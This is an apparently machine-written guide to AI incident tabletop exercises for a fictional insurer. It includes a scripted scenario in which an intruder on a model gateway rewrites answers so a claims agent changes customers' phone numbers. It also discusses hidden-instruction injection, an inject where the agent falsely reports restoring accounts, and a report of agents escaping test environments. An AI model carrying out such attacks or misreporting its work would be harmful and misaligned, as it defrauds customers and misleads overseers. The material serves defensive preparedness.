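The participants should be the people named in the plan: whoever is on call, the AI engineer, the head of claims, a lawyer, someone from communications, and the finance director, who can stop payments. The annual test under Part 500 has to include them anyway.

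Grance and colleagues list the exercise staff separately from the participants. Pellworth needs at least a facilitator and a note-taker. If one of its three security staff runs the session, a third of the team can't take part, so it should borrow a facilitator from internal audit or another insurer.

The model provider probably won't attend the exercise, so someone else can play its role and offer only the support guaranteed in the contract. If the contract doesn't mention support at night, that person doesn't answer calls made at night in the scenario.

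Halfway through the exercise, the facilitator can also send the incident commander out of the room, announce that they are on a flight, and see whether the deputy knows what to do. This takes no preparation and shows whether the plan depends on one person.

### Writing the injects

An inject is new information that the facilitator gives participants during the exercise. It is most useful when it makes someone choose, within a time limit, between two actions that each have a drawback.

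| Weak inject | Stronger inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may be compromised. | The agent has changed 12 more bank accounts since 09:00, and payments go out at noon. | Stop every payment, or only those 12? |
| The provider is looking into it. | The provider deletes its copies of the prompts at midnight unless a customer objects in writing. | Who writes, and what do they ask for? |
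| The press has heard about it. | A reporter will publish at 17:00 and asks how many customers lost money. | Who answers before the number is known? |

For each inject, the organiser should write down which action the plan calls for and what happens if nobody takes it. In the first example, if the team leaves the payments running, the next inject can be a report that £40,000 has gone. Six to eight injects are plenty for two hours, since eight leave only 15 minutes for each.

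At least one inject should depend on how models behave, or the session will be no different from an ordinary cyber exercise. Suppose the engineer sends the suspicious email to a test copy of the agent, and the agent ignores the hidden instruction. Some participants will want to rule out an attack, but one failed attempt to reproduce it isn't enough, because the model may respond differently each time. In another inject, the agent could report that it has restored all the bank accounts, which participants should verify in the database.

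### Running the discussion and assigning the fixes

The facilitator starts by explaining that nobody may touch a live system and that the aim is to find faults in the plan, not in people. Every written message should start with the word "exercise", in case someone forwards it to a colleague who doesn't know about the exercise.

After that, the facilitator's main job is to challenge vague answers. Participants tend to say "we'd revoke the key" without explaining how. The facilitator should ask who has permission to revoke it, where the instructions are and which other programs would stop working. If nobody knows, the note-taker records that and the discussion moves on, because guessing would use up time needed for the other objectives.

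The note-taker records each decision with the fictional time, who made it and what that person knew, because a decision that looks foolish at the end may have been reasonable at the time. When the exercise ends, the group should spend about 20 minutes discussing what went well and badly, while people still remember why they did things.

FEMA, the US emergency management agency, says the written report under HSEEP should cover strengths, areas for improvement, how well each capability performed, and corrective actions. Grance and colleagues' guide includes a sample report and sample guides for the facilitator and participants, so Pellworth doesn't have to design its own.

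The corrective actions are the part most likely to fail. A vague action such as "Improve logging" will probably still be unfinished next year. A better one has an owner, a date and a way to check the work. For example, by 18 December the AI engineer will set up storage of the full text of retrieved passages for 90 days, and the head of claims will check this by asking to see a passage from the previous week. A three-person team can't complete 25 of these actions, so it should choose perhaps five, starting with those that would have stopped money leaving the company.

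Grance and colleagues recommend repeating exercises periodically and after changes to the organisation or the plan. Giving the agent a new tool should count as such a change. Half an hour on one scenario is probably enough for a small tool, but not for one that can make payments.

### CISA's exercise in June 2024

On 13 June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. The four-hour exercise brought more than 50 specialists to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the participants included officials from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and foreign governments.

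Axios notes that CISA did not publicly disclose the simulated incident. But Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) describes three modules and a scenario in which hackers got past an AI defence agent that an organisation had customised for its email system.

An attack on an email filter suits a tabletop exercise because its first signs can look like an ordinary fault. Suppose the filter sorts 10,000 emails a day and gets 99% of them right. If an attacker gets 20 more malicious emails past it in a day, its accuracy falls to 98.8%, a change few people would notice. Rehearsing this attack lets a team practise recognising an incident as well as responding to it.

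The first two modules tested how the people already involved would limit the damage and share what they knew. Some government participants joined only for the third. According to Washington Technology, this was meant to simulate how companies would work with newcomers after an incident. If the officials had heard everything from the start, the companies would not have had to explain it to them, and any gaps in the companies' written records would have gone unnoticed.

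Pellworth can copy this on a small scale. The lawyer waits outside for the first hour, then comes in for a five-minute briefing and writes down what happened, which customers it affected and what remains unknown. The note-taker compares this account with the true scenario. The same differences would probably appear in Pellworth's first report to a regulator.

In September 2024 CISA held a second exercise, set in the financial sector. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises, so the second was probably about twice the size of the first. The specialists' suggestions went into the AI playbook CISA published in January 2025, which covers how companies can share information voluntarily and what CISA may do with it. Turning the lessons into a document other organisations could use was the best feature of the series.

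An insurer would need to change the format, though. CISA's exercise was about cooperation between organisations, and nobody in the room could have ordered another company to shut down a product. Pellworth's staff can shut down their own agent, so their exercise needs to make them use that power. Ten people around one table would also suit a single company better, because with more than 50 people and 240 minutes, each participant in CISA's exercise could speak for less than five minutes on average.

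Pellworth's scenario should cover one day of fictional time, with most of the exercise spent on the first few hours of that day. If a four-hour exercise covered 30 days, each minute of discussion would stand for three hours, and DORA's four-hour deadline would pass in 80 seconds. Long gaps in the scenario also let participants assume that somebody finished the difficult work in between.

The scenario also needs changing, because the AI in CISA's version defended an email system, while Pellworth's agent can change customers' records and send messages. In the exercise, Pellworth's staff should have to decide which of the agent's tools to disable and trace what it has done in the meantime.

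### What AI companies rehearse

Curi reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even power and water. It could begin when agents escape from a test environment or when someone finds a new way to misuse a model.

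These sessions are mainly about politics. Curi describes planning for a public revolt against the industry, mostly by educating members of Congress before they have to write laws in a hurry. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises and discuss a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. None of this shows whether either company has rehearsed stopping an agent and warning the people it has harmed.

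| Exercise | Who took part | Scenario | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, June 2024 | More than 50 people from companies and governments | Hackers get past an AI defence agent in an email system | How do we share information? |
| CISA, September 2024 | Probably about 100 people | AI incident in the financial sector | How do we share information? |
| AI companies, 2026 | Executives of each company | Catastrophic event, probably a cyberattack | How will the public and Congress react? |
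| Pellworth | About ten staff | Redirected claim payment | Who stops the agent, and how soon? |

Many of the insiders who spoke to Curi expect a major event within six to 12 months. They also want to influence the laws that would follow, so Pellworth shouldn't plan its year around their forecast. But the scenario suggests a useful inject for any company that depends on an outside model: at 10:00 the provider suspends the model for every customer and gives no date for its return. Curi notes that a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI has support from both US parties, so a government could one day order such a suspension. Pellworth's staff would then have to handle claims without the agent or the chatbot, perhaps for weeks, and may find that the person who knew the old procedure has left.

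### When to run a live drill

Discussion can show whether people agree on what to do, but not whether the technology will work as they expect. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether they had a documented process for doing so. A meeting can establish whether the process exists, but to find out how long a halt takes, someone has to time it on a real system.

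Grance and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hands-on event. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment. A test measures whether a system works in conditions as close as possible to normal operation. Pellworth can choose either of these or a discussion, depending on what it needs to know.

| What Pellworth wants to know | Best method |
|---|---|
| Does everyone agree who may switch off the agent? | Discussion |
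| When must we tell the regulator, and who writes the report? | Discussion |
| Can the analyst find what the agent read last Tuesday? | Functional exercise on a copy of the logs |
| Can we restore the agent's memory from a clean copy? | Functional exercise on the test system |
| How long do the agent's keys work after we revoke them? | Test on the test system, then on the live one |
| Can claims staff manage without the agent? | Test on the live system in a quiet hour |

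The discussion should usually come first because it takes little effort and shows which drills are worth running. A company shouldn't revoke live keys in a drill until it has agreed who is allowed to do so. But if an attacker could use a key to move money, discussion alone isn't enough.

A drill for revoking the agent's keys could go like this:

1. The engineer lists every program that uses the key and prepares a replacement.
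2. The head of claims picks a quiet hour and has staff ready to change bank accounts by hand.
3. The person on call, who should not be the engineer who built the agent, follows the annex and revokes the key. A colleague starts the clock when the order is given.
4. A script on another machine sends a harmless request with the old key every ten seconds. The clock stops when the requests fail and keep failing.
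5. The engineer installs the new key and runs a set of ordinary requests before customers' emails reach the agent again.

The script is necessary because revoking a key doesn't always cut off access immediately. A program may have exchanged the key for a temporary token that works for another hour, so the script should also try a token that it obtained before the drill began. If the key fails after four minutes but the token works for 60, the annex should list blocking the agent at the database as the first step and revoking the key as the second.

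An hour-long drill would create little extra work. At 40 changes of bank account a day, about five would arrive during the drill, and one employee could handle them by hand in 50 minutes. The greater danger is that some forgotten program uses the same key. Pellworth should agree in advance to install the replacement key early if anything besides the agent stops working. Such a failure would also reveal a use of the key that Pellworth's inventory had missed.

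### How many organisations rehearse

Most security professionals who answered ISACA's 2026 *State of Cybersecurity* survey said their organisation had never run an exercise on an AI incident. Reports put the figure at 71% or 64%, depending on which group of respondents they describe.

Mascellino (2026), in *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*, reports that 71% of organisations had run no such exercise, 30% had not begun to address their response to AI incidents, and 3% had mature, formal runbooks (step-by-step instructions) for them. Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, shows that the 71% covers only the 494 European respondents, and that the figure for the more than 1,800 respondents worldwide was 64%. The 3% and 30% are probably European too, because the other figures in Mascellino's article match Hinton's European column.

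| | Europe | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise on an AI incident | 71% | 64% |
| Regular exercises on AI incidents | 5% | 8% |
| High confidence in detection and response | 39% | 42% |

The worldwide figure includes the Europeans, so it understates the difference between Europe and everywhere else. With 1,800 respondents overall, the rate outside Europe is (0.64 × 1,800 − 0.71 × 494) / 1,306, or about 61%. That ten-point gap is too large to be chance in a random sample of this size. But the respondents may not be typical of security staff, and several could work for the same employer, so these percentages don't translate directly into shares of companies.

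Hinton also reports that 17% of survey respondents include AI incidents in broader cyber exercises and 16% plan to start exercises. Another 48% either have no AI playbook or don't know whether they have one. The most common subject of AI exercises is sensitive data exposed through AI systems (24%), followed by fraud or phishing carried out with AI (23%) and misuse of generative AI by insiders (21%). A company could rehearse all three without practising how to respond to an agent that makes a harmful mistake by itself.

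Two surveys for companies with a commercial interest in the results found similar problems. Hinton cites one for Cohesity, which sells data backup and recovery, in which 39% of 3,200 decision-makers said their plans fully covered attacks on AI systems. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* reports on another by Sygnia, an incident response firm. Of 600 senior security decision-makers, 73% said they would not be fully ready to carry out their plan in a major attack, although 99% of organisations had one. The 73% figure is weak evidence of poor preparation, because few honest managers would claim to be fully ready.

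### Whether exercises improve the response

All these surveys measure how organisations prepare or how ready they feel. They don't compare how organisations with and without exercises performed in real incidents, so they are very weak evidence that exercises work. In the table above, Europeans rehearse less and are less confident, but the difference in confidence is only three points, and a team's confidence can be misplaced.

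Even a comparison of real incidents could mislead. Companies that hold exercises probably also have more staff, better logs and managers who care about security, any of which could explain a faster response. A fair test would randomly assign half of a group of similar companies to hold a tabletop exercise, then give all of them the same surprise drill some months later. A sector group such as FS-ISAC could organise this, and its members would benefit from the drill whatever the result.

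Pellworth is too small to settle the question alone. Suppose it times each of its three security staff as they disable the agent, holds a tabletop exercise, and finds that all three are faster the next time. If the exercise had no effect and each person was equally likely to be faster or slower, all three would still be faster one time in eight (0.5³). With five people, all five would be faster about 3% of the time. Even then, they might be faster only because they had disabled the agent once before.

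Grance and colleagues recommend exercises partly as a way to find deficiencies in plans. Pellworth can check this more modest claim for itself, because it will know by the end of the afternoon whether the exercise has found any. If the exercise shows that the emergency number for the model provider belongs to a salesperson who no longer works there, it will have been worthwhile, provided that somebody corrects the number.

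## A worked exercise with its timings and scoring

Pellworth's exercise lasts three hours and simulates a fictional Tuesday when an intruder gets into the gateway and the agent starts changing customers' records. Any organisation with a gateway and an agent could run it after changing the names and numbers.

Two real flaws in LiteLLM make the scenario plausible. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) describes CVE-2026-42208, which gave attackers access to the gateway's database. Attackers were using the flaw within days of its publication. CVE-2026-42271 let anyone with an account run commands on the gateway, and CISA listed it as exploited in June (The Hacker News, 2026).

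The closest published scenario is Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), in which a booking company's support agent makes 214 changes to the records of 19 customers. The team has to consider a misleading support ticket, a programming error, a model update and a stolen credential. Pellworth's version adds reporting deadlines and a timed score.

### Objectives, people and starting facts

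ENISA (2026) recommends objectives with a clear measure of success, such as containing a phishing campaign within two hours. Pellworth sets three:

- The person on call orders the agent's editing tool off within ten minutes of hearing about unexplained changes.
- The team saves the evidence on the gateway before anyone patches it.
- The team starts each reporting clock at the right event and drafts the first report before it is due.

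Eight people take part: the head of security (who acts as incident commander), the analyst on call, the AI engineer, the engineer who runs the gateway, the head of claims, the finance director, a lawyer and the communications manager. Another insurer lends a facilitator. The third member of the security team takes notes and keeps time with a stopwatch, and the procurement manager plays the model provider, with the contract in hand.

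The participants receive the facts in the left-hand column below. Only the organiser sees the right-hand column.

| Starting fact | When it matters |
|---|---|
| Contractors reach the gateway over the internet | 08:40, because strangers can reach it too |
| The gateway holds 23 keys and 30 days of customers' questions | 09:10 and 12:30 |
| The agent can change phone numbers without approval | 09:40 |
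| Staff approve a new bank account after calling the number on file | 09:40, because a changed number defeats this check |
| Claim payments go out at 14:00 | 09:40 |
| A storm crossed Ireland overnight | 11:10 |

Every fact has a use later in the story. Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues adopted this rule over 28 exercises in France because details added only for realism can mislead participants (*Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training*, 2026).

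The organiser also writes down what really happened. Early on Tuesday an intruder used the flaw to run a program on the gateway. The program copied keys and customers' questions. It also changed some of the model's answers before they reached the agent, adding an instruction to change a customer's phone number. The intruder then asked for new bank accounts in those customers' names and answered the calls when Pellworth's staff rang to check.

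### The script

The session starts with a 15-minute briefing. The eight injects take two hours, plus a ten-minute break after the fourth, and the last 35 minutes are for discussion. Three hours is enough to talk through an incident, but Parenthoën and colleagues found half a day much too short when participants also had to work on a simulated network.

While the team discusses an inject, the story runs in real time. When the time is up, the facilitator moves the story clock to the next inject. The times in brackets are hours and minutes since the session began.

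| Story time | The facilitator reads | Decision | Good answer | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:40 (0:15) | Last night CISA listed a flaw in our gateway as exploited. Anyone with a key can run commands on it. We have an affected version. | Is this maintenance or an incident? | Name an incident commander; let only Pellworth's own systems reach the gateway; look for an intruder | Book the patch for Thursday, because the deadline allows three days |
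| 09:10 (0:25) | Last night's model bill is £18,400. It is usually £600. One key accounts for nearly all of it, the requests came from an unknown address, and nobody knows who owns the key. | Cancel the key or watch it? | Save the key's usage records, then cancel it | Call it a billing error and wait for the provider |
| 09:40 (0:35) | A customer asks why we changed her phone number. The agent has changed 31 customers' numbers since 02:15, and none of them had contacted us. Four then asked for new bank accounts. Staff called the numbers on file and approved all four. | Who stops what? | The analyst on call disables the editing tool; the finance director holds payments to all 31 | Ask the agent to explain itself or to undo the changes |
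| 10:10 (0:50) | The AI engineer gave a test agent the email that our agent was handling during one of the changes. Nothing happened. The provider updated the model last night. An analyst blames the gateway. | Which explanation do we act on? | Keep the tool off; list the evidence that would settle each explanation and who will get it | Blame the update, because it is the easiest to reverse |

After the break, the story resumes at 10:40.

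| Story time | The facilitator reads | Decision | Good answer | Common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 (1:20) | An analyst has found a program on the gateway that nobody recognises. The fixed version is ready. Installing it takes ten minutes and wipes the gateway's memory. | Patch now or save evidence? | Record open connections, cut the gateway off, copy its memory, disk and logs, then rebuild it with the fixed version | Patch at once, or leave the gateway connected while waiting for outside experts |
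| 11:10 (1:35) | The chatbot and the agent are both down. We have had 1,100 emails since midnight because of the storm. The call centre wants the service back by noon. | Reconnect or work by hand? | Stay off; take urgent claims first; write down the conditions for reconnecting | Reconnect the old gateway "just for reading" |
| 12:30 (1:50) | Somebody copied 30 days of questions from the gateway, some with bank details of customers in Ireland and New York. We asked the provider for the model's answers just before each of the 31 changes. It kept the text of only six. None of them orders a change of phone number. | What can we report? | Report the copying and what the six answers show; give the cause as under investigation | Wait for complete logs |
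| 15:30 (2:10) | A journalist has spoken to two customers and asks whether our AI is out of control. The story will appear at 17:00. | Who answers, and what do they say? | One named person gives confirmed facts only; staff call the 31 customers before 17:00 | Say that no data was lost, or blame the provider |

At 11:10 the participants should check whether their plan is realistic. If one in ten of the 1,100 emails is urgent and each takes ten minutes, the urgent ones need about 18 hours of work. Six claims staff could finish them in about three hours, so the agent can stay off and people with damaged roofs can still get help.

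The team may also do something the organiser didn't expect. Drawing on 25 exercises with 743 participants, mostly students, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* that an exercise can stall if its next step depends on an action that seemed obvious to the designer but that participants never take. In Pellworth's script, the intruder did the damage before 08:40, so the story can continue whatever the team decides. If the team patches the gateway at 08:40, the analyst finds the strange program in last night's backup instead, and the team has to manage without the memory. If nobody will disconnect the gateway at 10:40, the provider suspends all of Pellworth's keys at 11:10 because of the overnight traffic.

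### Telling the explanations apart

At 10:10 the team can't know why the records changed, and some people will want to argue about whether an attacker was involved. Pellworth's records changed on the same night as a suspicious bill, which may point to an attack. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents were unintentional, but those incidents date from 1988 to 2021, before companies gave agents access to customer records. Brennen also notes that finding the cause can take weeks, and recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before anyone uses it.

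The incident's label also depends on its cause. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "control incident" for significant actions by an agent that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. An action caused by a prompt injection counts as directed by an attacker, so it is not a control incident. Pellworth's team should leave the label blank and write down how it could test each explanation.

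| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction | The agent read text that asked for the change, and the provider's copy of the answer orders it |
| A malfunction | The provider's copy of the answer orders the change, but nothing the agent read asked for it |
| An intruder changing answers at the gateway | The provider's copy and the agent's copy of the same answer differ |
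| A thief with the agent's database password | The change appears in the database's log but not in the agent's |

If the six answers at 12:30 show that the model never ordered those six changes, neither a hidden instruction nor a malfunction of the model can explain them. That leaves the gateway and the stolen password, and the agent's own log would show which it was. The other 25 changes probably have the same cause, but the team has no text to prove it and shouldn't tell a regulator that it has proof.

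### The reporting clocks

The facilitator puts a sheet on the wall listing the clocks that apply to Pellworth, and the participants write in the start times themselves. The table shows the times for a team that gives the good answers. At the end, the facilitator reads a short epilogue that supplies what the team knows after Tuesday.

| Clock | Starts | Expires | What the team knows by then |
|---|---|---|---|
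| DORA, first report | Tuesday 10:50, when the team classifies the incident as major | Tuesday 14:50 | An intruder was on the gateway and copied questions; 31 records changed, probably not because of the model |
| DORA, outer limit for that report | Tuesday 09:10, when a stranger's use of a key comes to light | Wednesday 09:10 | The program on the gateway rewrote the model's answers |
| CISA's patching deadline, which Pellworth follows by choice | Monday, when CISA lists the flaw | Thursday | The rebuilt gateway is running with new keys |
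| GDPR | Tuesday 09:40, when the team learns of the changed records | Friday 09:40 | The intruder copied the questions of 2,300 customers |
| Part 500 | Tuesday 10:50 | Friday 10:50 | 410 of those customers live in New York |
| DORA, update | Tuesday 14:30, when Pellworth sends the first report | Friday 14:30 | No payment reached the intruder |
| New York's breach-notice law | Tuesday 12:30, when the team learns that somebody copied bank details | Thursday, 30 days later | The names and addresses of everyone affected |

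Unauthorised changes to personal data are a breach under GDPR, and the changes in this exercise could send a claim payment to a thief. Teams are likely to start the GDPR clock too late, at 12:30, because copied data looks more like a breach than a changed phone number does.

The Part 500 clock is also easy to miss. It is safest to start it at 10:50 too, because an incident that must be reported to the Irish supervisor must also be reported to New York.

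DORA's four-hour reporting deadline has a different weakness, because it runs from when the company itself classifies the incident. A team that waits until 12:45 to classify it can report as late as 16:45 and still appear to be on time. The score therefore includes how long the classification took.

The first report falls due while the story clock jumps from 12:50 to 15:30, so participants may assume somebody sent it. Before the jump, the facilitator asks who wrote it and what is in it. Four sentences on paper are enough, but intending to write them doesn't count.

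### The scoring sheet, filled in

There is little research on how to score a tabletop exercise. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers, only three of which dealt with assessing the people involved. Parenthoën and colleagues have a list of observable actions, such as notifying regulators and asking for evidence to be preserved, but they haven't yet tested whether different observers would give the same marks. Pellworth's sheet therefore relies on times and counts, which depend less on the observer's opinion.

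An item earns two points if the team meets its target. If the team misses the target, a timed item earns one point if it took no more than twice the target time, and a counted item earns one if the team reached at least half the target number. Anything worse earns nothing. The results are for an imagined team on Thursday 10 December 2026.

| Item | Target | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to name an incident commander | 5 | 4 | 2 |
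| Gateway keys with a named owner, from the real inventory | 23 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 0 |
| Minutes to name who may switch off the agent | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Minutes to order the editing tool off | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Changed records with payments on hold before 14:00 | 31 of 31 | 31 of 31 | 2 |
| Explanations listed with evidence that would test them | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Minutes to show, from real logs, what the agent read before one change last week | 15 | Not found | 0 |
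| Gateway evidence saved before patching (memory, disk, logs) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Minutes from 09:40 to starting the GDPR clock | 20 | 33 | 1 |
| Minutes from 10:40 to classifying the incident under DORA | 20 | 38 | 1 |
| First DORA report on paper before the clock jumps | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Statements to the journalist that the team could support | All | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24 points** | | **12** |

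Two of the items use Pellworth's real systems. Before the session, the gateway engineer prints the list of keys. During the break, the AI engineer looks for the agent's log of one real change. For a broader version, SANS, a security training organisation, suggests picking a service account at random and timing how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the past 90 days and what it can reach.

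The total of 12 is a poor measure of whether Pellworth is safe, since the scoring counts a journalist's question and a missing log equally. It also can't be compared with another company's total. The individual results are more useful, especially if the note-taker records the reason for each one.

The analyst on call took 11 minutes to deal with the agent because they were using an old copy of the annex, which required permission from the head of claims. The delay did little harm in this exercise, as the agent was changing only about one record every 14 minutes. The agent in Synergetic Solutions' scenario made 214 changes in 75 minutes, and at that rate an 11-minute delay would mean another 31 changes.

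### Three fixes

The three items with no points become the first fixes.

| Result | Fix | Owner | Due | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes to name who may switch off the agent | Delete old copies of the annex; give everyone on the rota a one-page card with the rule and the steps | Head of security | 17 December 2026 | On Sunday 20 December, an unannounced call: the analyst on call disables the tool on the test system within ten minutes, without asking anyone |
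| No log of what the agent read | Repair the log; send an alarm if no entries arrive for an hour | AI engineer | 18 December 2026 | On 12 January 2027, somebody stops the log on the test system without warning, and the alarm must reach the person on call within 75 minutes |
| 12 of 23 keys had no owner | Find each key's owner; suspend unclaimed keys for a week, then cancel them | Gateway engineer | 15 January 2027 | On 22 January, internal audit asks for the owner of every remaining key |

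Each retest repeats the task that went wrong, because a signed form confirming that staff have read the new card wouldn't show that an analyst can use it on a Sunday.

Internal audit has to check every key rather than a sample. If three of the 23 keys still had no owner, a random sample of five would miss all three 46% of the time.

Suspending an unclaimed key before cancelling it lets the engineer restore it quickly if something important stops working.

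### How exercises fail

A facilitator who wants the session to go well may ask, "You'd copy the memory first, wouldn't you?" If the team agrees, the score sheet will show that it saved the evidence. One paper in the 2024 review distinguishes facilitators' errors of commission, such as this hint, from errors of omission, such as leaving a group stuck. Parenthoën and colleagues help a stuck team by making the clues gradually more obvious. If that fails, they pause the exercise for less than 15 minutes to explain how to approach such a problem. At Pellworth, an answer that follows a hint should earn no points.

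Asking questions is safer than giving hints. If someone offers to "check the policy", the National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) suggests asking which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded.

If the engineers are absent, the session may seem to go better than it should. The managers could agree within a minute that "IT will isolate the gateway" without anyone in the room knowing that this also stops the chatbot. *Understanding Collaborative Challenges in IT Security Preparedness Exercises* describes the same tabletop exercise at three organisations in the electric power industry, and concludes that a response team must be selected carefully to include the right skills. ENISA likewise warns that an exercise without key vendors leads to false confidence. Pellworth should postpone the exercise if both of its engineers are ill on the day.

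Before the imagined session, the AI engineer told the organiser that the agent's log existed. During the break, the engineer found that the log had stopped on 19 November after a software update, and nobody had noticed for three weeks. The facilitator therefore withheld the agent's copies of the model's answers at 12:30, and the team couldn't tell whether the intruder had altered the answers or stolen a password. Google Cloud recommends checking regularly that logs are still arriving.

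Parenthoën and colleagues warn that injects can pile up until participants can no longer take them in. Pellworth's facilitator will notice this when people stop asking questions and agree with whoever spoke last. The remedy is to drop an inject, and the journalist's call is the easiest to lose because none of the three objectives depends on it.

If the 2027 report again recommends finding an owner for every key, then the 2026 exercise found the problem but Pellworth didn't fix it. A rushed ending can cause this. Vykopal and colleagues (2026) found that trainees consistently wanted more time for discussion than the schedule allowed, and they warn that people may leave without committing to a next step. Pellworth's session therefore reserves 35 minutes for the closing discussion.

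Exercises can lead to lasting changes. *Why municipalities need to conduct more cybersecurity exercises* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports on a study of their long-term effects, based on interviews with eight people in four Norwegian municipalities. The municipalities had revised their plans, and two had created new roles to coordinate the IT and crisis teams. The sample is too small to show how common such changes are.

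Next year's exercise needs a new scenario, because the participants will remember this one. Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026) offers one in which outside AI agents change settings on a company's client sites. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), wrote another that includes poisoned training data and an AI supplier.

The session should still open with the old list of fixes, and the facilitator should repeat each retest before reading the first inject. If the agent's log has failed again, reminding the same engineer is unlikely to help, so the finance director should either pay for someone to maintain the log or take away the agent's permission to change records.
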